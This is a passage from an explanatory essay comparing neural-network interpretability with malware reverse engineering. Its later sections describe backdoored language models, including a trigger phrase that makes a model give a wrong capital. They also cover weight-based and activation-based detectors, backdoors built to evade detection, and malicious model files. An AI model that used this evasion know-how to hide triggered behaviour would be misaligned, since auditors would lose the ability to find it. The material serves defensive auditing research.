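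The resemblance to branching code is limited because the attention layers and the router still process every token, and a long answer may use most of the experts at some point. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that many designs intended to make a network's activations interpretable from the start have performed worse than ordinary models and still let superposition "sneak through".

### When the rest of the network compensates

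Small changes easily break software. In the string-copying function, the byte `75` means "go back to the start if the last byte wasn't zero". Changing one bit turns it into `74`, which means "go back if it was zero". Given the text "Lima", the function would then copy the L and stop. This helps analysts, who can disable one instruction and see what goes wrong while the rest of the program follows the same rules as before. Some malware restarts parts that an analyst has shut down, but only because somebody wrote code to do so.

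Networks can compensate for damage without any code written for that purpose. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. Attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and could teach it to cope with damage.

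In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the compensation with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and their measure was the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Some components of the attention layers, called retrieval heads, find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of the name the model is about to predict.

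When Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads, they could account for the whole result with one equation:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the removed heads' direct contribution, and H is how much Mary's lead actually shrank. R is the part that returned because the copy-suppression heads had less to suppress. B is the net change in all other components, and N comes from a final step that rescales the numbers. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of compensation. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and rescaling for the rest.

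They then compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they considered damage that should have reduced Mary's lead by 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated by about 0.55 logits, so Mary's lead ended up slightly larger than before. A researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the removed heads did nothing useful. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, Mary's lead still fell by about 0.38 logits, so the same experiment would have given roughly the right answer. A second family, OPT, showed the same trend.

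The problem may therefore be less severe in large models, but 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the result concerns one task. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they damaged heads without removing them. Rounding the weights of ten heads in the smallest model very coarsely reduced those heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

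Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is less mysterious than it looks. Instead of deleting a component, they changed its value in steps. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The experiment moved those neurons from their normal value for a statement (λ = 1) through the midpoint between the pair (λ = 0) to their value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much a later component supported the right verdict, and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

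E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the undamaged model, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 1 at the midpoint and 4 after a full swap. The component was opposing the main neurons all along, and its opposition faded as their signal did, but a researcher who compared only the first and last values might think that a backup had switched on. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, as in the example, and the other 16 reinforced the main neurons.

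This fits Gupta and colleagues' findings on copy suppression, which also exists before any damage. Ahmad and colleagues tested a similar task in the smallest version of GPT-2, and seven of the ten heads they could test each followed a line with a negative slope. They claim a single explanation for something Rushing and Nanda had earlier judged too noisy to have one, but they base it on narrow evidence. They had selected components connected with words for truth and falsity, and the line holds only within the range of values that occur naturally. It seems safe to conclude that a part whose removal changes nothing may still matter, so researchers should also measure its direct contribution and change it gradually where they can.

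### No programmer to second-guess

Yona's habit of thinking like the programmer works because programmers choose among a fairly small number of sensible designs, but training sets a network's weights without a programmer making those choices.

A researcher who asks "how would I have done this?" can look for the wrong mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. No programmer would write a fish detector that looks for fingers. Programmers also have a reason for nearly everything they write, even if they later forget it, whereas interference weights can be side effects that do nothing for the network's task.

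The fingers do make sense to someone who has seen the training photographs, since people like to be photographed holding a fish they have caught. Instead of asking about the programmer, researchers can ask what would have reduced the error on the training examples. This question is probably more useful for explaining a mechanism than for predicting one, since few people would have guessed the fingers in advance.

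Yona's advice for difficult binaries may be more useful. In the same notes, he imagines a file extracted from an internet router, without documentation, for an unknown operating system and perhaps an unfamiliar processor. An analyst can't guess the programmer's style, but can ask what the software must do. If it runs on a processor, it must contain loops and move data in and out of memory. Likewise, a model that correctly completes the sentence about Mary and John must use information that distinguishes the two names, such as the fact that John appears twice. Researchers can search for that information without assuming anything about how a person would have stored it.

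Malware authors pack their code and add checks for debuggers to hinder analysis. Weights from ordinary training have no author, so nobody has deliberately made them hard to read. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model, however, may try to hide it.

### Is there an equivalent of library code?

Decompilers can recognise library functions because compilers put copies of the same code into many programs. Networks have nothing comparable, except when developers build one model from another's weights. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights even if they learn the same task, so an exact signature taken from one would almost never match the other. A useful signature would have to describe what a network's parts do or how they connect.

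Newer results support a limited version of the universality hypothesis, the idea that separately trained networks develop similar features. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two toy networks from different random starting points and compared the connections between features. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. Comparing models might therefore help separate useful connections from interference. But the researchers had defined the toy networks' features, so they already knew which ones corresponded. In real models, researchers would first have to find the matching features.

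The experiments on true and false statements found a similar structure at different locations in four models from different companies. In Llama, a single neuron in layer 18 carried about half of the effect. Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each had a pair of neurons at other depths. A search for neurons that separate true statements from false ones could succeed in all four models, but nobody could use a neuron's location in one model to find the neurons in another.

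*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied seven families of open models. Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total that passes through the whole model. In five of the families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite, the additions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, whereas layers that simply built on one another would score 0 or higher. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it either, possibly because of differences in their design.

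This mechanism recurs, but it isn't universal. It also makes features harder to track, because a feature found in the output of one layer may not survive the next.

The same mechanism may matter more in one model than in another. The copy-suppression heads reduce Mary's lead by an amount equal to about 25 percent of its final size in the smallest Pythia model, and about 5 percent in the largest. This is a problem for Nanda's proposal to study a toy model and then scan a real one for the same fingerprint, because the scan could correctly find a part that has little effect. None of these studies measures what share of one model's features reappears in another, so they don't yet provide the basis for a signature collection like the one Hex-Rays uses.

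### What the network analyst can do

Researchers who have a network's weights can read every intermediate value without the network interfering. Malware can check for a debugger or a virtual machine and behave differently if it finds one, but a network can't react to having its activations recorded, because recording them doesn't change the calculation.

Interpretability researchers can also change any value by any amount. A debugger lets a malware analyst edit memory too, but there is no meaningful instruction halfway between the x86 opcodes `75` (jump if not zero) and `74` (jump if zero), whereas a neuron can be set to half its usual value. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment depends on this, because they needed several points to see a line and a deletion would have given them only one.

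A network's calculation is also repeatable in principle, because the weights and input determine every value, whereas a program's behavior often depends on the date, the contents of a disk or, as with WannaCry, the reply from a distant server. In practice, a network's results can vary slightly because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit, and hardware that does many additions at once may not keep to one order. Chatbots also usually choose among likely words at random, though developers can make those choices repeatable.

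Gradients have no close equivalent in machine code. A gradient shows how much the output would change if each weight or activation changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network calculates this for all of them. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs 2, 5 and 9, raising the second weight by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.05. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and interpretability researchers can use the same calculation to find the parts of the network that influence a result. Patrawala and colleagues used it to examine how each layer responds to the previous one. They found a set of directions in which a layer almost completely cancels the previous layer's output, and a smaller set in which it strengthens that output.

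Gradients describe only small changes, however. In the third row of the table of readings, feature 2 has a value of 0.4 and a reading of −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. A slightly larger value would still give zero, so the gradient of feature 2's reconstruction with respect to its value is zero, even though a value of 0.6 would make the feature appear in the output.

Finally, developers can study how a model formed. Malware analysts sometimes collect successive versions of a program, as they did with WannaCry, but they rarely see the author's drafts. A developer may have the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many stages of training, and can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Some open models come with checkpoints too. Patrawala and colleagues used those of OLMo 7B to find when the cancelling between layers began. They found no consistent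 sign of it after 5 percent of training. By 21 percent it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread, so the model learned it rather than getting it from the architecture.

Checkpoints don't by themselves reveal causes. Gupta and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training and saw copy suppression broadly rise and fall with the middle layers' tendency to favour the right name too strongly. They suspect that suppression develops to correct this excess, but note that they only observed the two changing together. Testing the idea would require intervening during training, which a developer can do but an outsider with only the finished weights can't. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model have neither checkpoints nor weights, so they start with less than a malware analyst, who has the binary.

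## Can a neural network be decompiled?

Neural networks are easiest to turn back into programs when people built them from programs. The trading firm Jane Street published one such network as a puzzle. The firm also described how one student solved it, using most of the reverse engineer's methods on weights instead of machine code.

### A program hidden in a network

The puzzle included all of the network's weights but didn't explain the network's purpose. The network accepted up to 55 characters of text and output 0 for almost any text a person might enter. Jane Street says it released the puzzle in February of the year before it wrote its account, most likely 2025. Another solver's account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), gives February 2026 and lists 2,721 layers of weights.

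The student, Alex, plotted the last layers and saw that every weight was a whole number. Training would almost never produce such weights, so someone had designed the network by hand. He worked out that the final two layers check whether two 16-byte numbers are equal. One number comes from the earlier layers. The other is fixed and sits in the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. If *v* is a byte of the first number and *x* is the matching byte of the second, the network calculates

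ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. For *x* = 200, this gives:

| v | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 − 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 201 | 0 − 2 + 2 | 0 |
| 202 | 1 − 4 + 3 | 0 |

The last neuron adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all sixteen bytes match. Alex now knew which number had to reach these layers, but not which text would produce it.

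He spent hours tracing connections by hand without finding a part he could understand. Then he converted the whole network into a set of equations and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the equations. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

So he simplified the network. In about 1,500 layers, 80 percent of the neurons only copied a value from the layer before. Each had one incoming connection with a weight of exactly 1, so he could merge it with its source. Some neurons had only positive incoming weights, so ReLU never changed their values and he could connect their inputs directly to the next layer. He also merged neurons with identical inputs. A decompiler similarly deletes values that a program never uses. His changes reduced the network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

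Next he calculated the largest value that each neuron could reach. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a solver for true-or-false statements. The solver cut the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day, but then made no more progress.

Alex then stopped analysing the network and thought about the person who had made it. A solvable puzzle that resisted every search probably contained a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash. The layer widths also followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, once every 48 layers. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all of them do. To identify the function, he entered some text into the network, calculated several hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and found that the MD5 hash matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

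Although MD5 can't simply be run backwards, anyone can hash guesses until one gives the right result. Jane Street had made guessing easy by choosing two lower-case English words separated by a space. Alex's first list, the 10,000 most popular words, was too short, but he found the answer with a longer one.

### What the hand-built weights made possible

The steps that worked were shortcuts that analysts ordinarily use. Alex thought like the designer, as Itay Yona advises, and recognised a repeating pattern. Then he ran an experiment that would have come out differently for another hash function. He didn't need to understand the arithmetic in between, which includes an adder that takes up about 20 layers.

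These shortcuts worked because a person had built the network. The layer widths repeated because the designer had laid out the hash function block by block. In an ordinary network, the developers choose the widths before training, so an analyst can't use them to infer anything about what the network has learned.

The reductions depended even more on hand-built weights. A neuron with a single incoming weight of 1 copies its source exactly. In a trained network, a similar neuron might have one weight of 0.998 and hundreds of others close to zero. Merging it with its source would change the output slightly, and the errors from a million such merges could add up. Superposition would make merging harder still, because a neuron that carries parts of several features isn't a copy of any one neuron.

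The guess that the network computes MD5 was good enough to solve the puzzle, but even in this tidy network it was slightly wrong. If the text had more than 32 characters, the output was not its MD5 hash. Alex matched the network's neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which record the length of the text. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so a length of 384 bits should take up two bytes, 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256). The network put 384 in the first place and 0 in the second. Finding the fault took Alex two days, and when he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident.

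### From programs to weights and back

Researchers can also produce networks like this automatically. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer. `select` chooses which positions in a text to use, `aggregate` averages the values at those positions, and other operations change the value at each position separately.

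Tracr can supply any number of programs together with their weights, which Thurnherr and Riesen used in 2024 to train a decompiler. Their model reproduced more than 30 percent of the test programs exactly, and over 70 percent of the programs it generated behaved like the originals. In the same year, Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS, which extracts Python code from small networks that were trained rather than compiled. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks.

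Decompiling a network whose weights were written directly is weak evidence that anyone can decompile a trained one, because the two kinds of weights differ greatly. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examines networks whose weights a language model wrote without training. In 21 released transformers of this kind, 99 percent of the weights were exactly zero, and 95 percent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The paper calls its own written networks, which play simple games, "programs in network form". A single standard training update destroyed most of one network's success.

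Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started with small trained transformers. The first of their method's two steps rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP, without interpreting it. This program behaves exactly like the network, provided that one of the network's rescaling operations can be replaced with a simpler one.

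But the program is enormous, because it needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. It starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. A layer with four attention heads raises the count to 11, and a second layer of the same size raises it to 56. By the same count, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 49 trillion variables.

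The second step makes the program readable by removing every part that has little effect on the output. It works in stages so that it never has to write out the full program. Where possible, it also replaces tables of learned numbers with standard operations such as "the same token" or "the previous position". Huang and colleagues accept the result if, for at least 90 percent of inputs, it matches the network's predictions at every position that counted in training.

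One task is to find the more common symbol in a sequence. A short program for this averages the tokens at all positions with equal weight. For `aabab`, the average is 0.6 for `a` and 0.4 for `b`, so the program answers `a`. The method recovered a program based on such counts, as well as programs that copy a sequence or keep track of open brackets.

Decompilation often succeeded with networks that could handle longer sequences than those in their training data, and failed with networks that could not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second group uses more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble a program. That is plausible, but the simpler rescaling operation also tends to work only in the first group, so some failures may come from the method instead of the networks.

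Another option is to design networks that are easier to decompile. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a "Discrete Transformer" that training gradually pushes towards definite choices instead of mixtures. They could extract programs from it about as well as MIPS does on the tasks that both can handle, and could also handle tasks whose intermediate values are not whole numbers. They chose this design because superposition makes extracting programs from an ordinary transformer so difficult. Their success doesn't help someone who wants to know what an existing ordinary transformer does.

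### Splitting the weights into parts

A language model does too many things to be written as one short program. Some researchers therefore try to split its weights into parts that they can study separately, an approach called parameter decomposition.

The network that stored three features in two numbers is a good example. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and it is the sum of three simpler matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the rest to zero:

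| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Part 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part 2 | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| Part 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If only feature 1 is present, the network needs only part 1. Removing the other two parts changes the unwanted readings from −0.5 to 0, but ReLU would have turned them into 0 anyway. Each of these parts has a clear meaning, unlike the two numbers in the middle of the network.

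*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for a good decomposition. The parts should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. Without the last requirement, a researcher could treat the whole network as one part.

Braun and colleagues' method starts with a set of candidate parts and trains them. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the network's output. It then runs the network with only the most important parts and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. Other terms in the training objective push the parts to add up to the original network's parameters and penalise complicated parts. In tests on three toy networks whose mechanisms were already known, including one that spread its calculations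 over several layers, the method recovered the mechanisms with only small errors. However, each part had as many parameters as the whole network, so applying the method to a language model would take far too much computing power.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced parts that take far fewer numbers to store. Each part now belongs to a single weight matrix and is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but a part of this kind needs only 1,536.

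The new method also has a stricter test for whether a part is unimportant. Suppose one part raises the score of a word by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test might classify both as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the output. The new method requires that the unimportant parts can be weakened or removed in any combination. It can't try every combination, so it tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage. This precaution is sensible because some components of a language model readily compensate for others.

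They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them to process each token. A researcher can list the roughly 2 percent of parts that mattered at one point in a text, much as a malware analyst can list the instructions that ran.

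Many of the parts respond to recognisable kinds of text. For example, two parts in one attention layer together detect "it" with a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they hand-edited the weights it uses to predict words for emotions. The model is much closer to a real language model than bracket-counting networks are, but at 67 million parameters it is still tiny by current standards.

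### Can a language model read weights as text?

All of these methods run the network many times. In November 2026, several papers examined a more direct method, in which a general-purpose language model reads the weights as a list of numbers. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the idea to a post that Takehi and colleagues published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 2 November. They reported that GPT-6 Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by changing 0.016 percent of the smaller model's weights.

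*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested only the reading, with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. The test networks classified images and had about 125,000 weights each. Claude received all the weights as text, rounded to three decimal places. It had no tools, so it couldn't run the network or use a calculator.

In one impressive deduction, Claude inferred from the weights file that Ahmed had stopped training a network after only three updates. Such networks keep running records of how much their values vary. Each record starts at 1 and retains 90 percent of its old value at each update. Many of the records were near 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9.

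Claude did much worse at explaining what the networks were for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude correctly identified it as the training data for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Ahmed then rearranged the network's outputs so that the vehicles had different numbers. Claude still recognized that the four vehicle outputs belonged together, but it named them by the usual order and so mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

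Claude made similar mistakes with other networks. One classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy, but Claude identified it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled its output for trees "frog". When Ahmed scrambled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, Claude became less confident but still guessed CIFAR-10, and it didn't notice the scrambling.

Guessing from familiar patterns can be a reasonable method. Alex guessed this way when he suspected a hash function, but he could then run the network and compare the results. Claude could not, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be beyond any reader. Ahmed also ran most tests only once, did not ask Claude to calculate an output, and does not claim to refute Takehi and colleagues. Still, the results show that when a model names a famous dataset, this is poor evidence that it has understood the weights.

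Ahmed mentions a more promising system, Weight Oracles, which trains language models specifically to read weights and leaves some of the calculation to ordinary code. Its developers report up to 99 percent accuracy at simulating small transformers. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that general-purpose models can write working networks but are not yet precise enough to repair faults reliably.

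### Casper's argument

Claude's mistakes fit an argument that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into two steps. Researchers first form a hypothesis about what the network computes, and then test it. He thought testing was manageable, but that finding the hypothesis was about as hard as some notoriously difficult problems in computer science.

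Decompiling a neural network resembles different programming problems depending on where the researcher starts. Writing a program from a description of the task is program synthesis, and inferring one from examples of its inputs and outputs is program induction. Starting from the weights is like translating one programming language into another when the first is unreadable. Casper said that interpretability had made progress by choosing problems with easy hypotheses, and he didn't expect much more progress that way without a great deal of automation.

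Filan replied that interpretability researchers have an advantage over people who write programs from scratch, because they can use the task, the examples and the weights together. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no reason it would get around the proofs that such problems are hard in general.

Filan also suggested the more modest goal of a tool like a type checker, which finds certain mistakes in source code, such as adding a number to a name, without working out what the program does. A similar tool might flag the parts of a network that deserve a closer look. Casper liked this idea, although he couldn't think of many examples. They also discussed giving networks a more readable structure from the start, as Zhang and colleagues later did. Casper thought researchers had neglected this approach, even though it would probably reduce performance somewhat.

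Some commenters on the blog series where Casper first made the argument were less convinced. They pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that helped with real ones, and that it was too early to judge a small field.

The puzzle supports Casper's division into two steps, since Alex spent days looking for a hypothesis but could then test MD5 with a simple comparison. The work on RASP complicates that division, because Huang and colleagues got a complete and correct program from the weights without any hypothesis. The program was too large to read, so the hard part became simplifying it. They also used the kind of task Casper complained about, one that a person could easily program.

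His argument is strongest against full reconstruction. A researcher with a narrower question may need a hypothesis about only a small part of the network.

### Testing a decompiled network

To test a hypothesis of this kind, researchers usually substitute it for the network, or for part of it, and measure how much performance suffers. For a language model, the usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Bushnaq and colleagues rebuilt their model from its parts in several ways:

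| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 6.7 percent, and a loss of 2.94 corresponds to about 5.3 percent. The last column shows that, with only the parts that supposedly matter, the model is no better than the original was after about 12 percent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an earlier method reached 10 percent when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though such different models are hard to compare.

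The parts also failed a harsher test, in which a search looked for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant ones. The model's predictions changed moderately after 20 rounds of searching and beyond recognition after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but the result shows that the "unimportant" parts can be weakened without much effect only in some combinations.

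If a recompiled program matches the original byte for byte, it is guaranteed to behave the same way on every input. Substitution is a much weaker check, because a good loss shows only that the substitute did well on average on a sample of text.

Researchers can't easily adopt the stricter check, because an explanation of a network doesn't determine its weights. Compiling an extracted RASP program with Tracr would produce a network full of zeros and whole numbers, which wouldn't match the trained one even if the program were correct. Braun and colleagues point out that different weights can produce the same behaviour, so they require the parts to add up to the original network's weights as well as reproduce its outputs.

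An exact match is possible in a less useful sense. The full RASP translation is exact if its assumption about rescaling holds, and the parts of a decomposed model add up to the original weights once the small remainder is included. But nobody can read the full translation, and the decomposition requires all 10,000 parts at once. Researchers have to remove something to make the explanations short enough to understand, and then they have to rely on averages.

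An average loss can hide the behaviour a security analyst would look for. Suppose a substitute matches the original everywhere except on one token in a million, where the original follows a hidden instruction and the substitute doesn't. Even if the substitute's loss on that token were 10 higher, its average loss would rise by only 0.00001.

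## Can hidden behaviours in a language model be found the way malware is found?

A model's average performance can hide a backdoor, so an auditor has to look for one directly. Malware analysts' tools can do part of this job almost unchanged, because a downloaded model may contain ordinary malicious code along with the weights. Harmful behaviour that the network itself has learned is much harder to find.

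### Malicious code in model files

Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. Python runs these instructions when someone loads the file, including any that an attacker has added. Some newer formats, such as SafeTensors, hold only weights and can't run code.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares two ways of finding malicious model files. Static scanners search a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they can miss attacks that use other functions and flag harmless models that use listed ones. The paper's own tool, ModelShield, works more like a sandbox. It loads the model, gives it a made-up input and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files or contact other computers. Loading a model can produce thousands of harmless system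 calls, so ModelShield tracks which ones the model file caused. It then looks for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file of login details and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

Researchers used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about 1 in 2,600 for that site. One was presented as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading the model gave an attacker remote control of the computer. People downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it.

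Four static scanners found between 12 and 38 of the 41 malicious models. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 came from its own results. For a fairer test, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed 8 as malicious. ModelShield had found 5 of these 8, so the real total was probably higher than 41. Only about 1 in 70 of the static scanners' alarms was correct, which is an example of the base-rate problem.

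In another test, ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless files from a labelled collection, but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. Of the missed files, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these just printed a message. Others needed software that the test computer lacked. Three of the static scanners caught at least 75 of the 84, but each wrongly flagged between 16 and 91 harmless files. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool.

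Malware scanners that inspect files or monitor system calls would not detect a model that has learned to name the wrong capital of Peru after a secret phrase. The model makes the same system calls whether it answers Lima or Quito, and its file may contain nothing but weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for code in model files, but treats a backdoor in the weights as a subtler problem that calls for other methods.

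### Looking for a trigger in the weights

One option is to examine the weights without running the model, much as a scanner examines a file. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Chandan Khilar does this for the capital-city model, whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:". The auditor needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and about five clean models made from that original.

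The method starts by subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(trusted)

If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a certain word, the matrices that first process this word should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, the method takes the list of numbers *x* that normally represents the token at a given layer. It gets this list by running the original model, which the auditor trusts. It then calculates

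σ = ‖ΔW x‖

which measures how much the change in the weights affects that token.

This score is nearly useless alone, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. Khilar found that the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method therefore compares each token's score with its average μ and its usual spread *s* among the clean models:

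z = (σ − μ) / s

With invented numbers, two tokens might look like this:

| Token | σ in the suspect | Clean average μ | Clean spread s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 39 | 2 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

The change in the weights affects "the" far more than "ledger", but this is normal for "the", so only "ledger" stands out. The method repeats the calculation at several early layers, keeps each token's highest z-score, ignores punctuation and very short fragments, and returns one token. For the real model, it returned "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

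Khilar planted all the backdoors, using trigger phrases that were invented after the formula was finalised. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two models with roughly 360 million parameters each. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with the adjustment for clean models and none without it.

The method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. An attacker can more easily remove a trace that the backdoor doesn't need. Khilar tried to defeat the method in several ways. It withstood most of them fairly well, but found no triggers in two kinds of model built to evade it, 16 of one kind and 8 of the other. In the second kind, the backdoor worked as well as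 ever.

It may also stop working on larger models. Researchers often score detectors by the chance that they rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to detect backdoors without a clean model for comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, such as whether any neurons never respond. Its training examples included about 4,400 networks with various harmless defects but no backdoors. To test it, they planted backdoors in 50 networks, left another 50 clean, and combined the model's answers to 13 questions into one suspicion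 score for each network.

On the standard kind of backdoor, the language model scored 0.93 on average over five runs. A further test used four kinds, and compared the language model with a formula that people had designed to detect the standard one:

| Kind of backdoor | Hand-made formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Built to evade such formulas | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Uses a different part of the network | 0.52 | 0.74 |
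| Faint and less reliable | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The formula is like a malware signature, since it works best on the attack its designers had in mind and is no better than guessing on two of the others. The language model is more useful to an auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect. Surprisingly, its overall score was lower, 0.73 instead of 0.81, when it had first learned to simulate the networks step by step. Kabra and colleagues think this is because most of the questions are about statistical properties of the weights, and answering them doesn't require simulation.

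The tested networks had only about 2,000 parameters each, while the smallest GPT-2 has about 60,000 times as many. Kabra and colleagues regard scaling up as the main unsolved problem, because the language model would have to process far more weights than it can handle.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Reverse engineers often compare two versions of a program to see what an update changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) similarly compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, recorded a middle layer's activations on the first five tokens of each passage, and averaged the difference at each position.

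They interpreted this difference in two ways. The first was to convert it into related words, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. The second was to add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When they did this and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes. The web passages had nothing to do with baking, so the fine-tuning had affected the model's activations even on unrelated text.

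Minder and colleagues then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the results, GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as it was when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. They tested 33 fine-tuned models from several research projects, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, and others had been trained to hide a word or express a love of cats.

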